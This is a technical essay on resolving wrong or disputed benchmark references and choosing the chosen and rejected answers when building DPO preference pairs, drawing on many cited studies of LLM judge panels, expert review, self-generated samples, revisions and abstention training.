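The simplest way to deal with a disputed item is to leave it out. *Q-Reflector* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this when training a model to judge whether an action on a phone screen had worked. The dataset had 880 recorded actions with human-checked labels. The model gave five verdicts on each action, and a verdict that matched the label could be paired with up to two that didn't. The researchers excluded actions whose labels remained in dispute, as well as those where the model's verdicts were all correct or all wrong.

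This left 559 pairs. Each action gave at most two pairs, so they came from between 280 and 559 of the 880 actions. The researchers don't report how many disputed items they dropped. This number is worth recording because, if it is high, the labels or the instructions to labellers may need work.

Dropping an item takes almost no work and can't produce a reversed pair, but it loses real errors. If a developer dropped every mismatch of the 97% model above, 29 of the 49 discarded items would be genuine errors. Disputes are also more common on hard questions, so the remaining pairs would teach the model mostly about easy ones. It makes more sense to drop an item only after someone has tried and failed to settle it. *EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese recruitment benchmark, marks such items as pending instead of forcing a label on them. A final check of its labels found 395 of 400 correct.

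### Correcting the reference

If the question is sound, the developer can keep the item by correcting its reference answer, but then has to regrade all the answers. Changing the reference for the pens question from 77 to 43 replaces the twelve bad pairs with the fifteen good ones.

Correcting a reference answer can take an expert hours when the problem is hard, and the new answer can also be wrong. Having a language model do the repair takes less effort but is risky. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) had a language model rewrite faulty items from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, and an automatic checker found new flaws in 56–68% of the rewritten items. No expert confirmed those flaws, and many may have been minor faults of wording, but the result is a good reason to have someone check a repaired item before using it. The platinum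 audit removed about twelve questions for every reference it corrected, so correction will probably save only a small part of the faulty items.

### Recording a tie

For the ambiguous question about Mira giving away 2, neither 58 nor 36 is wrong, so preferring one over the other would be arbitrary. The developer can record a tie. The standard DPO loss doesn't handle ties, so the two answers can't form a pair, but the record is still useful because either could be the chosen answer in a pair that rejects 62, which is wrong on both readings.

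Judges should be allowed to declare a tie, because otherwise they will pick a winner anyway. In *ZOOWORK-SHOPRANKER*, Xue, Liu and Hu (2026) gave three language models this option when comparing products for online shoppers. All three models abstained on 12,350 of the 23,000 product pairs. On another 139, the models that did choose disagreed. The researchers discarded both groups.

That left 10,511 pairs without a conflict. All three models chose the same product in only 1,843 of them. In 4,223, two models abstained and the label rests on the third. Ties are natural between similar products and should be rarer when the answer is a number. But any panel whose judges may abstain can produce labels that rest on one vote, so it is worth storing how many judges chose a side along with the final verdict.

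### Blind judging and the order of the answers

A judge who knows which answer came from the benchmark may defer to it, while one who knows that a strong model disagreed may favour the model's answer. In blind judging, the developer hides the source of each answer and calls them A and B. Language models can also favour whichever answer comes first, so the developer randomises the order or, as NVIDIA did, asks for a verdict in both orders. Xue and colleagues counted a judge as abstaining if it chose a different product when they swapped the order. Judging in both orders doubles the number of calls to the judge, but it stops a preference for the first answer from deciding the label.

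Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, used a small set of disputes to test the effect of hiding the source. Their system, also called Theoria, breaks a solution into steps, gives a justification for each and has language models check them, then either certifies the answer or declines to. The researchers ran it on 185 questions from a cleaned-up subset of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions written by experts. Theoria certified 105 answers, of which 96 matched the answer key and nine didn't.

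Four model judges voted on each of the nine disputes, first without knowing which answer was Theoria's and then with both answers identified. They could vote for Theoria, the key or neither, and a verdict needed at least three votes. In both rounds, the panel sided with Theoria on two questions and with the key on one. The researchers classed the other six as ambiguous.

The vote counts changed on six of the nine questions when the sources were revealed, though the researchers conclude that revealing them had minimal effect. On one question, three votes for Theoria in the blind round became one for Theoria and two for the key. On another, Theoria gained the vote it needed for a verdict. The votes may vary from run to run, and nine questions are too few to distinguish that variation from an effect of revealing the sources.

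Theoria's score changes considerably depending on how the ambiguous disputes are counted. It scores 96 out of 105 (91.4%) against the key, 98 (93.3%) with the two disputes it won, and 104 (99.0%) with the six ambiguous ones as well. The researchers also report a "favorable" score of 105 out of 105, which credits Theoria even with the answer that their own panel rejected. A developer building preference pairs doesn't have to credit either side in an ambiguous dispute. They would consider correcting two of the nine disputed references, keep one, and leave out the other six.

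### Why a panel of models is weaker than it looks

A vote among language models is cheap and fast, but the models learn from similar text and tend to make the same mistakes. If nine judges instead made their mistakes independently, and each was right more often than not, the majority should be right far more often than any one of them.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 test items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the majority label as correct.

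For each judge, Kohli recorded a 1 for every item it got wrong and a 0 for every item it got right, then calculated the correlation between the records of each pair of judges. If $k$ judges have an average correlation $\bar\phi$, the number of independent votes they are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

Averaging the votes of the $k$ judges removes only as much random error as averaging $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent votes. Nine judges count as nine independent votes with no correlation and as one with perfect correlation. Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine counted as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391 ≈ 2.6.

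The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, while a simulation with independent judges of the same quality predicted about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8%. On two further datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting. On a test where judges pick the better of two answers, which is closer to the task of building preference pairs, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.0 independent votes.

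Even unanimous judges can be wrong. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them, whereas they would have been right on 99.99% if they had been independent. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so the judges may do better on questions with clear answers, but disputed items rarely have clear answers.

Choosing more varied judges helps only a little. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent votes, and that using different model families, prompt styles or training seeds did not remove the shared errors. Two copies of a model that differed only in training seed had error correlations of 0.36–0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models.

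A panel's verdict also means different things for weak and strong models, because of the calculation at the start of this section. Suppose a unanimous panel is right 91% of the time, whether or not the reference is correct, and it votes against the reference. For the model that is right on 60% of sound items, about 5% of mismatches have wrong references. The chance that the panel has found one is

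$$\frac{0.05\times0.91}{0.05\times0.91+0.95\times0.09}\approx 35\%$$

so about two-thirds of the references it overturned would have been right. For the 97% model, the starting share is 40% and the same verdict is correct about 87% of the time. The figures are only illustrative, but they show why a developer training a weak model shouldn't let a panel of models rewrite the answer key.

Both calculations also assume that the judges' errors are independent of those of the model being trained. If the judges tend to make the same mistakes as that model, they will support its wrong answers against correct references, and the panel will do worse than calculated.

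### Escalating to experts

Experts are expensive, so it makes sense to use them only for disputes that cheaper methods can't settle. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, do this for mathematics problems written and answered by language models. One model flags another's question or answer as faulty, and a panel of other models votes on the claim. If the panel is unanimous, its verdict stands. Otherwise, people with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science decide. If the first reviewer has low confidence, a second reviews the case, and a third breaks any tie between them. The researchers drop cases that the reviewers can't decide.

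The experts only had to check claims, not solve whole problems. Each claim had to point to something specific, such as a counterexample or a wrong step. For an answer of 77 to the pens question, the claim would be that the solution adds 17 where the question says Mira gives pens away. For a faulty question, the claim could point to two readings that lead to different answers. Checking such a claim is much easier than solving a hard problem, and even GPT-3.5, the weakest model in the study, did it well enough to leave the final ranking of the models almost unchanged. However, failing to find a mistake doesn't prove that an answer is right.

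Labelling 352 questions and some 2,500 answers took Marro and colleagues about 90 hours, and model use cost about $3,300, including preliminary studies. The design's main weakness is that no person looks at the unanimous cases. Kohli's panel was wrong on about one in eleven of those, so a developer who uses the same system should have experts check a sample of them.

Expert review can greatly change the labels. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had annotators and GPT-5 check chatbots' answers to medical questions for factual errors, section by section. Where the annotators disagreed with one another or with GPT-5, medical experts and fact-checkers reviewed the section. Measured against only the sections on which the annotators had been unanimous, 2% of GPT-5's warnings were correct. When the researchers added the reviewers' decisions, the figure rose to 90%, whether they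 used the medical experts' decisions or the fact-checkers'. The annotators had missed most of the errors, so a developer who relied on their labels would have trained a model to ignore real mistakes in medical advice.

The 90% is probably somewhat too high. The reviewers read comments from GPT-5 and the annotators before making their final decisions, and the researchers note that a persuasive but incorrect comment could have swayed them. GPT-5 had lower precision on new runs, whose warnings the reviewers had not examined. The experts also disagreed among themselves. Two medical experts reviewing the same section agreed 81% of the time, and two fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time. In 12% of their judgments, the medical experts said they would need to do more research. So one expert's decision is good evidence about a disputed item, but it doesn't always settle it.

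### The agreements that nobody checks

Most of these audits checked only items where a model's answer differed from the label. Nahum and colleagues assumed that a label was correct if the models agreed with it. Vendrow and colleagues point out that their counts are a lower bound, because they never inspected questions on which every model gave the reference answer.

Reviewing only mismatches makes a model look better than it is. Suppose that, in the earlier benchmark of 1,000 items with 20 wrong references, a model is right on 882 (90%) of the other 980. It reproduces 5 of the wrong references, disagrees with the other 15, and is right on 12 of those. Its true score is 882 + 12 = 894, but the uncorrected benchmark gives it 882 + 5 = 887, which is 7 points too low. If reviewers check every mismatch correctly, they will credit the model with the 12 right answers but won't notice the 5 wrong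 answers that match the references. Its score then becomes 882 + 12 + 5 = 899, which is 5 points too high.

The effect on preference pairs depends on how developers select items for review. A pair built from a model's own samples always includes an answer that doesn't match the reference, so checking every item with a mismatch would cover every pair. That is too much work for most developers, who are likely to check only the items on which the model usually or always disagrees with the reference. Suppose the reference for the pens question is wrongly given as 77, and the model answers 77 six times and 43, the correct answer, twice. This looks like an ordinary item that the model gets right 75% of the time, so nobody reviews it, and it yields twelve pairs that all mark the wrong answer as preferred.

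The remedy is to check a random sample of all the items, including those on which the model and the reference agree. Three outside experts answered 176 questions from *HEART-Bench* (2026), which asks how a given character would act in various situations, without seeing the key. All three chose the key's answer on 157 questions, and two of the three chose it on the other 19. A fourth expert then reviewed those 19 and upheld the key every time, but this expert could see the key, so those decisions are weaker evidence than the blind answers.

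Random checks can find mistakes even after a careful review. *LongBanana* (2026), an image-generation benchmark, reviewed all 46,700 of its labels, then audited 5,604 at random and corrected 3.34% of those, also checking related labels when it found a mistake. A smaller sample can still put an upper limit on the error rate. If a developer checks 300 random agreements and finds no wrong references, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the agreements have one.

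## Where the chosen answer comes from

Once a developer has confirmed that an answer is wrong, they need a better one to pair with it. Suppose the model has answered the pens question with "5 × 12 = 60, and 60 + 17 = 77". The chosen answer can come from five sources.

| Source | Chosen answer for the pens question |
|---|---|
| Reference text | The benchmark's own text, which may be a written solution or only "43" |
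| Own sample | One of the model's five right answers |
| Correction | The wrong answer with its mistake repaired: "5 × 12 = 60, and 60 − 17 = 43" |
| Stronger model | A new solution from a more capable model |
| Abstention | "I don't know" |

A good grader would accept the first four equally. They affect training differently because DPO acts on the whole text, including its wording, length and method.

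Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, worked out which model would minimise the DPO loss for a given collection of pairs. If $\pi_c(y\mid x)$ and $\pi_r(y\mid x)$ are the probabilities that answer $y$ turns up as the chosen and as the rejected answer, and the two are drawn independently, that model is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\propto\left(\frac{\pi_c(y\mid x)}{\pi_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_0(y\mid x)$$

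If the rejected answers are ordinary samples from the starting model, then $\pi_r=\pi_0$. With β = 1 the two cancel and leave $\pi_c$, so ideal training produces a model whose answers are only as good as the chosen ones. A smaller β amplifies the difference between chosen and rejected answers. An answer twice as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones has its weight multiplied by 2 when β = 1, and by 2¹⁰ = 1,024 when β = 0.1. Pairs built from benchmark errors reject only the wrong samples, so the cancellation isn't exact, but the chosen answers still determine the target. In experiments, Pan and colleagues found that better chosen answers consistently improved the trained model, while changing the quality of the rejected answers made little difference.

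They also give a theorem that a training step doesn't change the probability of a good answer that never appears in the pairs. This can hold exactly only if a model can adjust each answer separately. Real models use the same weights for all their answers, so training on one solution affects similar ones. Still, DPO has no direct way to promote a solution method that none of the chosen answers uses.

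### The reference text

Many benchmarks supply only a final answer. If the chosen answer to a subtraction problem is "43" and the rejected one is a worked solution ending in 77, the model could learn to leave out its working rather than to subtract correctly. A bare reference answer is therefore more useful for grading responses than as a chosen answer.

Complete reference texts can also be worse than what a model writes. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, tested this on FLORES-200, a well-regarded collection of human translations. They used 2,009 sentences for each of ten directions, to and from English for German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian. GPT-4 and ALMA, a translation model with 13 billion parameters, translated the same sentences. Two automatic evaluators, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, then scored the human translation and both model translations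 against the original sentence, without using a reference for comparison. Their scores agree well with human judgments.

| Translation | Into English, KIWI-XXL | Into English, XCOMET | From English, KIWI-XXL | From English, XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 85.31 | 88.82 | 87.85 | 94.42 |
| ALMA | 88.33 | 92.68 | 85.62 | 93.07 |
| GPT-4 | 89.21 | 94.66 | 87.30 | 94.21 |

Both models' translations into English scored higher than the human references. KIWI-XXL scored ALMA's version above the reference for 73% of sentences, and XCOMET did so for 60%. One reference, for example, kept the abbreviation "CEP", while both models wrote out "Provisional Electoral Council". The references had the highest average scores for translation from English, but the evaluators still scored the model's version higher for 35–49% of sentences. Neither people nor models consistently produced the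 better translation, so a developer who always chose the reference would have marked the worse translation as preferred in many pairs.

For each sentence, the researchers therefore averaged the two evaluators' scores for the human reference, the GPT-4 translation and the ALMA translation. They used the highest-scoring version as the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one, and discarded the third. Human references made up between 17% and 27% of the resulting data, depending on the language. The rejected translations were often good, and were rejected only because the other two versions scored higher.

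Training ALMA on these pairs with standard DPO slightly lowered its scores. With the researchers' own loss, which drops the starting model and adds a term that raises the probability of the chosen answer, the average KIWI-XXL score rose from 82.66 to 85.74 for translation out of English and from 81.50 to 82.43 for translation into English. The researchers had used the same evaluators to select the training data, so the gain could have reflected the evaluators' biases. To test this, they rebuilt the pairs using KIWI-XXL alone, and the XCOMET scores rose almost as much as they had with pairs selected using XCOMET. Four bilingual readers also rated the model's English translations of 400 Chinese sentences from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The average rating rose from 4.86 to 5.16 out of 6. The readers did not rate the human references, however, so the finding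 that the references were worse rests on the automatic evaluators.

Using human-written text as the chosen answer doesn't guarantee that the model will learn to produce it. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) reports the results of running DPO on pairs in which people had written both answers. In every combination of model and dataset, training widened the gap between chosen and rejected answers but made human-written answers less probable. When the model had first been fine-tuned to imitate human answers, DPO made its output less like them in all four combinations. Supervised fine-tuning is a more direct way to train a model to reproduce the reference text.

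Reference text is most useful as the chosen answer when the model can't yet answer correctly itself and the text contains a complete solution that someone has checked.

### The model's own correct samples

When the chosen answer is one of the model's own samples, the two answers in the pair have a similar style, so correctness accounts for more of the difference between them. Training then makes the model more likely to give an answer that it already gives sometimes.

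*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan et al., 2024) built such pairs from GSM8K's roughly 7,500 training problems. It started with Llama-2-70B-Chat, which got 55.6% of the test problems right, and repeated the following steps for four rounds.

1. The current model writes 30 solutions to each problem.
2. A program extracts each final answer and compares it with the reference answer, which splits the solutions into a right pool and a wrong pool.
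3. The program goes through both pools in parallel to make ten pairs per problem, and starts a pool again from the top when it runs out. With the pens question's five right and three wrong answers, the fourth pair would combine the fourth right answer with the first wrong one.
4. The model trains on the pairs, of which there are 55,000–60,000 in each round, and becomes the starting model for the next round.

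The loss was DPO with β = 0.1, plus a term that directly raises the probability of the chosen answer. In the last two rounds, the researchers raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3, hoping the improved model would still produce enough wrong answers.

Accuracy on the test problems rose to 73.1%, 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% in successive rounds. The last round added only half a point, which suggests that the model had little left to learn from the same set of problems. The researchers also trained the same model in other ways to see which parts of the method mattered.

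| Training | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| Imitating the dataset's written solutions | 63.5% |
| Imitating the chosen answers | 65.2% |
| Imitating the chosen answers, twice as much data | 66.9% |
| DPO without the added term | 61.8% |
| Imitating the chosen answers, then DPO without the added term | 60.3% |
| Full method, one round | 73.1% |
| Imitating the chosen answers, then one round of the full method | 73.1% |
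| Full method, one round with twice as many pairs | 74.8% |
| Full method, two rounds | 78.0% |

Imitating the chosen answers, nearly all of which the model had written, worked slightly better than imitating the human solutions. But each problem had more chosen answers than human solutions, so the source may not explain the whole difference. Including the wrong answers helped much more. Imitation made the rejected solutions more likely along with the chosen ones, whereas the full method made the rejected ones less likely. Without the added term, however, the pairs were of limited use because of how the DPO loss works. Doubling the number of pairs from the first model gained 1.7 points, while new pairs from the improved model gained 4.9. This fits Lanchantin and colleagues' finding that fresh samples work better than fixed ones, though Pan and colleagues cite other work in which relying too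 heavily on a model's own samples made training unstable.

Much of the first round's gain may have come from making the model more consistent. Before training, taking the most common of 32 answers raised its accuracy from 55.6% to 70.7%, close to the 73.1% that the trained model reached with a single answer. But consistency can't explain everything, because accuracy with voting also rose, to 88.7% after four rounds.

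The method also worked on harder mathematics and on science questions. On the MATH benchmark, three rounds raised accuracy from 12.5% to 20.8%, while DPO without the added term left it at 12.4%. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, accuracy rose from 77.8% to 86.7%. Lucky guesses must have put some bad reasoning among the chosen answers there, but not enough to prevent the gain. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test doesn't measure whether the reasoning improved, so the gain is only a weak argument for keeping such questions.

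On the science questions, the model's own samples also yielded fewer pairs each round, falling from about 20,000 in the first to 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third, because the model had stopped making mistakes on many of the questions.

When there is no reference answer, a developer can use a reward model to pick the best of the model's own samples. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports an experiment that replaced the chosen answers in an existing dataset this way. The trained model's answers earned higher rewards, including on unfamiliar kinds of prompts, and repeating the process with the improved model's samples raised the rewards again. Higher rewards are weaker evidence than correct final answers, since reward models confuse right and wrong solutions.

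### When the model has no correct sample

If all 30 solutions to a problem are wrong, the pool of correct solutions is empty. For GSM8K, Pang and colleagues avoided this by adding the dataset's written solution to that pool for every problem. This keeps the hardest problems in the training data, but it also means that a wrong reference solution can be used as a chosen answer.

Suppose the written solution to the pens question wrongly ends in 77, and the model gives the correct answer, 43, all 30 times. The grader rejects every answer, so the right pool contains only the written solution. The program then builds ten reversed pairs from this one bad item, each with the written solution as the chosen answer and a different correct response from the model as the rejected one.

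ARC comes without written solutions, so the researchers skipped any ARC question for which the model had no correct sample. Under that rule, the faulty pens item would have produced no pairs. But if even one of its 30 samples had ended in 77, that sample would have counted as correct, and the reversed pairs would have returned. Skipping protects against wrong references best when the model is strong, because a strong model is less likely to reproduce the mistake.

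Taking the chosen answer from the model's own samples excludes questions it never solves, and how many hard questions are lost depends on the number of samples. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem fails all of eight attempts 66% of the time, but all of 30 attempts only 21% of the time. At a 1% chance, it still fails all 30 attempts 74% of the time. More sampling recovers some of these questions, but a solution that is the only correct one in 30 is more likely than usual to be right by luck. A reasonable compromise is to skip unsolved questions by default and add the written solution only after someone has checked it, because wrong references are most common among questions where the model always disagrees with the reference.

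### A corrected version of the wrong answer

A developer can also ask a person or a stronger model to correct the wrong answer while changing as little as possible. For the pens question, the correction keeps "5 × 12 = 60" and replaces the addition with a subtraction. The two answers then differ only where the mistake was, so the model is less likely to learn something irrelevant.

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, compared revising a model's answers with other ways of building pairs. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 32,000 prompts, mostly ordinary requests without a reference answer, and GPT-4 Turbo revised each answer. The revision became the chosen answer and the original the rejected one. They also built three other datasets: one in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote its own answers from scratch, one in which it judged two answers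 from Llama, and one from existing judgments of other models' answers.

The similarity between the two answers in a pair is the number of tokens that appear in both divided by the number that appear in either. It averaged 43% for revisions, 39% for pairs of Llama's own samples, and 24% for answers that GPT-4 Turbo wrote from scratch. Llama's own samples therefore provide much of the same benefit as revisions without a second model.

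The revisions produced the best results of the four datasets. Training on them with the researchers' new loss raised Llama's score on MixEval-Hard, a demanding general benchmark, by 7.65%, closing 45% of the gap to GPT-4 Turbo. Because the strong model wrote the chosen answers in both the first and second datasets, its strength alone can't explain why the revisions did better.

A reviser sometimes changes more than the mistake. In an example from the paper, Llama miscounted the Parisian restaurants in a table. GPT-4 Turbo corrected the number from two to three, but it also added an unrelated remark about Paris's "iconic status as a culinary capital". Its instructions had asked for more clarity and engagement as well as correctness. A developer repairing benchmark errors should probably ask only for correctness.

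Corrections also need checking. Changing only the final number in the pens solution would give "60 + 17 = 43", which a final-answer grader accepts although the step is false. If the reference is wrongly given as 77 and the model correctly answered 43, a reviser who sees the reference has to invent an argument for the wrong number. Letting the reviser find the mistake without seeing the reference, then grading the corrected answer like any other, is safer. This works best when the wrong answer is mostly sound. If its whole approach was hopeless, the correction amounts to a new solution.

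### A stronger model's answer

A stronger model can supply chosen answers for questions that the model being trained always fails. It can introduce methods that the weaker model would rarely or never produce in its own samples. But its answers also differ from the weaker model's in vocabulary, layout and length, and DPO rewards all of these differences. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues report that training on high-quality answers can even make a model worse if the two answers in each pair differ in several uncontrolled ways.

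*DCRM* (2025), which classifies preference datasets by how their developers built them, describes a type that always uses the stronger model's answer as the chosen one, without comparing individual answers. This takes little work, but the stronger model is better only on average, so some chosen answers can be wrong. A model that scores 95% on a benchmark probably gets more than 5% wrong on the questions that a weaker model fails. When there is a reference answer, there's no reason to take this risk, because the developer can grade the stronger model's answer too.

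When a stronger model supplies the chosen answers, it has to be stronger than the model being trained, and old datasets may no longer meet that condition. In UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the chosen answers. Even if a pair is labelled correctly, a model that normally writes answers worth 9 out of 10 may get worse when trained to prefer an answer worth 8 to one worth 6.

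Choosing between the model's own answers and another system's can improve training. Results fell for translation into English when Xu and colleagues left GPT-4's translations out of their triplets, and for translation from English when they left out translations by ALMA, the model being trained.

### An abstention, and who should write it

Sometimes the best available answer is an admission that the model can't answer, and the developer has to decide how to word it. A related experiment with refusals suggests that the wording matters. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Bilibili trained a model with 1.9 billion parameters to refuse unsafe requests. In both versions of the training pairs, the rejected answer was the model's normal response. In one version, the chosen answer came from a collection of refusals that people had written.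 In the other, it was the model's own refusal, generated with a system prompt that told it to refuse.

The team kept the second version. The human refusals had high perplexity, meaning that the model assigned their wording low probability, and training the model on them made it refuse too often and lose earlier abilities. Li and colleagues report that the model's own refusals had neither effect, though they give no figures. How specific the refusals were may also explain the difference. In the example they print, the human refusal is a general apology that would fit any question, while the model's own refusal is about computer viruses, the subject of the request. A model can learn to repeat a general apology everywhere, but a refusal that mentions the request is harder to reuse where it doesn't belong. The same method should work for abstentions, since a developer can prompt a model to explain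 what it would need to know.

Pairs that favour abstention need to be balanced by pairs that favour answering, or the model may learn to abstain from everything. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, used both kinds for a model that hallucinated software tools. When a request required a tool that was missing, the chosen answer admitted this and the rejected one made up the tool and its output. When the tool was available, the chosen answer used it correctly and the rejected one refused to help.

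The model, ReCall-7B, had become much worse in this respect when it learned to use tools through reinforcement learning. The researchers tested it with requests that each needed one of 296 tools, none of which it had. In one test it had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one.

| Model | Invented or misused a tool, no tools | Invented or misused a tool, irrelevant tool | Score on tasks with the right tools |
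|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| ReCall-7B | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| ReCall-7B, told not to use missing tools | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| ReCall-7B after DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

DPO was far more effective than an instruction in the prompt, but the model lost about half of the skill that reinforcement learning had added. It still invented tools more often than it had before reinforcement learning. Yin and colleagues call the trade-off unavoidable, but a single DPO experiment on one model doesn't establish that. A different balance between the two kinds of pairs might have preserved more of the skill.

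Results also vary greatly between models. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) reports tests of models that answer questions about images. After DPO, one model refused 88.7% of the time when the image didn't contain the answer, while two others refused 40.4% and 31.1% of the time. Nearly a quarter of the first model's responses mixed a refusal with an answer, so a grader that only searches for a refusal would overstate the improvement. According to a literature review in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), abstention learned in one subject area often doesn't carry over to others.

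Prompting can also fail to make a model refuse only when it should. *Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes small models that answered questions from supplied documents. When told to refuse if the documents were insufficient, they often refused even when the documents contained the answer. Without that instruction, they no longer refused reliably when the answer was missing.

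It helps if the abstention includes something a grader can check. *Abstain-R1* (2026) used RLVR to reward a 3-billion-parameter model for abstaining on unanswerable questions and correctly explaining why they couldn't be answered. The model improved on these questions and still did well on answerable ones. If the pens question didn't say how many packs Mira bought, a good chosen answer would point out that this is missing rather than just say "I don't know", which would be equally true but would fit any question.

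### When "I don't know" should win

On a benchmark that gives no points for either a mistake or an abstention, guessing is always the better strategy, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out. A developer who wants a model to abstain has to decide how bad a mistake is. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c. A model that is right with probability $p$ earns $p-c(1-p)$ on average by answering, which is better than abstaining only if

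$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

If the penalty for a mistake equals the reward for a right answer (c = 1), the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If the penalty is three times the reward, the threshold is 75%.

The same rule can guide how pairs are built. The developer samples the model several times and pairs each answer with an abstention, choosing the answer when it is right and the abstention otherwise. The eight samples for the pens question would give five pairs that discourage abstaining and three that encourage it. Every pair has the same weight at the first DPO update, so the net effect is to discourage abstaining. If the developer counts each pair that favours the abstention $c$ times, the direct push towards abstaining is proportional to $c(1-p)-p$, which is positive exactly when $p$ is below the threshold. The balance changes during training, so the developer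 should recount with new samples.

With c = 3, this procedure would teach the model to abstain on the pens question, because 62.5% is below 75%. Pairs that prefer 43 to 77 are better here, since the model could learn to subtract more reliably instead.

If a question instead asks for an obscure fact, such as the year a particular village hall opened, and the model gives eight different years, careful reasoning won't produce the right one. An abstention is then the better chosen answer, unless the developer wants to teach the model that particular fact. The correct year from the benchmark would be more useful to a reader than "I don't know", but training on it rewards the model for stating a precise date without any basis. The model will probably do the same for the next village hall and be wrong.

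The rejected answer should then normally be one of the wrong years. If one of the eight guesses happened to be right, that sample can be left out, since rejecting it in favour of the abstention would train the model against a true statement.

Questions that can only be answered by looking something up are an exception. One request in the tool study asks for the current time in a particular place. A model without a clock might guess correctly, but Yin and colleagues told their judge to count any direct answer as a hallucination, because a real answer has to come from a tool. In such cases the developer should choose the abstention over even a correct answer, since the aim is to train the habit of checking.

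A developer can't tell from repeated sampling alone why a model failed a question. The model may fail all eight attempts because the sum is hard, because it never learned the fact, or because the reference answer is wrong. If the reference is wrong, all eight answers may be correct, and pairs that prefer an abstention would teach the model to withhold something it knows. A developer should therefore resolve disputed items before using abstentions as chosen answers, then check whether the model had any way to work out the answer to each remaining question.

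## Which wrong answer to reject, and where in it the error lies

The model answered the pens question with 77 twice and 53 once, so a developer has two wrong answers to choose from when picking one to reject. The developer could also write a wrong answer, for instance by changing the digits in a correct solution. DPO acts on every difference between the chosen and rejected answers, so a rejected answer is useful only if the mistake is the main difference. It may also make sense to reject only part of an answer, since a solution that ends in 53 can be correct until the subtraction.

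### The model's own errors and planted ones

Using the model's own wrong answers as the rejected ones trains it against mistakes it makes, roughly as often as it makes them. Making a wrong answer less likely does little good if the model never writes it. But a good model makes few mistakes, and some of the answers that the grader marked wrong will be right. The developer can instead plant an error in a correct answer, which gives a rejected answer for any question and allows a choice of the kind of mistake.

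The simplest way to introduce an error is to corrupt digits. In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2025) split the written solutions to GSM8K's 7,473 training problems into steps, about four or five per problem. Each prompt was the question and the steps so far. The chosen answer was the next step, and the rejected answer was the same step with every digit replaced at random, so "60 − 17 = 43" might become "38 − 92 = 06". They skipped steps without digits. For comparison, they also had other models write the rejected steps.

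| Source of the rejected step | GSM8K accuracy of Falcon2-11B |
|---|---|
| No training | 54.7% |
| None (imitating the correct steps) | 55.4% |
| Corrupted digits | 58.9% |
| Llama-7B, a smaller model | 56.1% |
| Falcon2-11B after training on corrupted digits | 55.7% |
| Gemma-2B, a much smaller model | 53.7% |

Corrupted digits did best, but the comparison doesn't cleanly separate planted errors from natural ones, because the other models sometimes wrote correct steps and the researchers corrupted the digits in those too. When Mistral-7B was the model being trained, the advantage over Llama-7B's steps shrank to one point (42.7% against 41.7%), which is within the sampling error of a test with 1,319 problems.

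Corrupting digits also produces only a narrow range of errors. It can teach a model to copy numbers and do sums correctly, but it never turns a minus into a plus, so it can't produce the mistake behind 77. It would produce the mistake behind 53 only about once in a million tries, because five of the six digits in "60 − 17 = 43" would have to stay the same and the 4 would have to become a 5.

A language model can plant more realistic errors. In *SeaPO*, Rao, Liao and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite good answers from UltraFeedback to include one type of mistake: "correctness" (wrong facts or calculations), "logic" (contradictions or unsupported conclusions) or "hallucination" (invented facts). They trained mainly with KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from answers labelled good or bad without needing pairs. DPO gave a similar average, 69.4 against KTO's 70.2. The table shows results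 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The last column averages seven scores, including ones for coding and general knowledge.

| Rejected answers | GSM8K | MATH | TruthfulQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.5 | 47.2 | 42.4 | 64.3 |
| UltraFeedback's own | 73.4 | 46.8 | 51.0 | 65.7 |
| Planted, no type specified | 70.8 | 56.6 | 55.6 | 68.5 |
| Correctness | 69.6 | 54.7 | 57.8 | 68.3 |
| Logic | 71.8 | 54.5 | 59.5 | 69.1 |
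| Hallucination | 74.4 | 53.7 | 60.8 | 69.9 |
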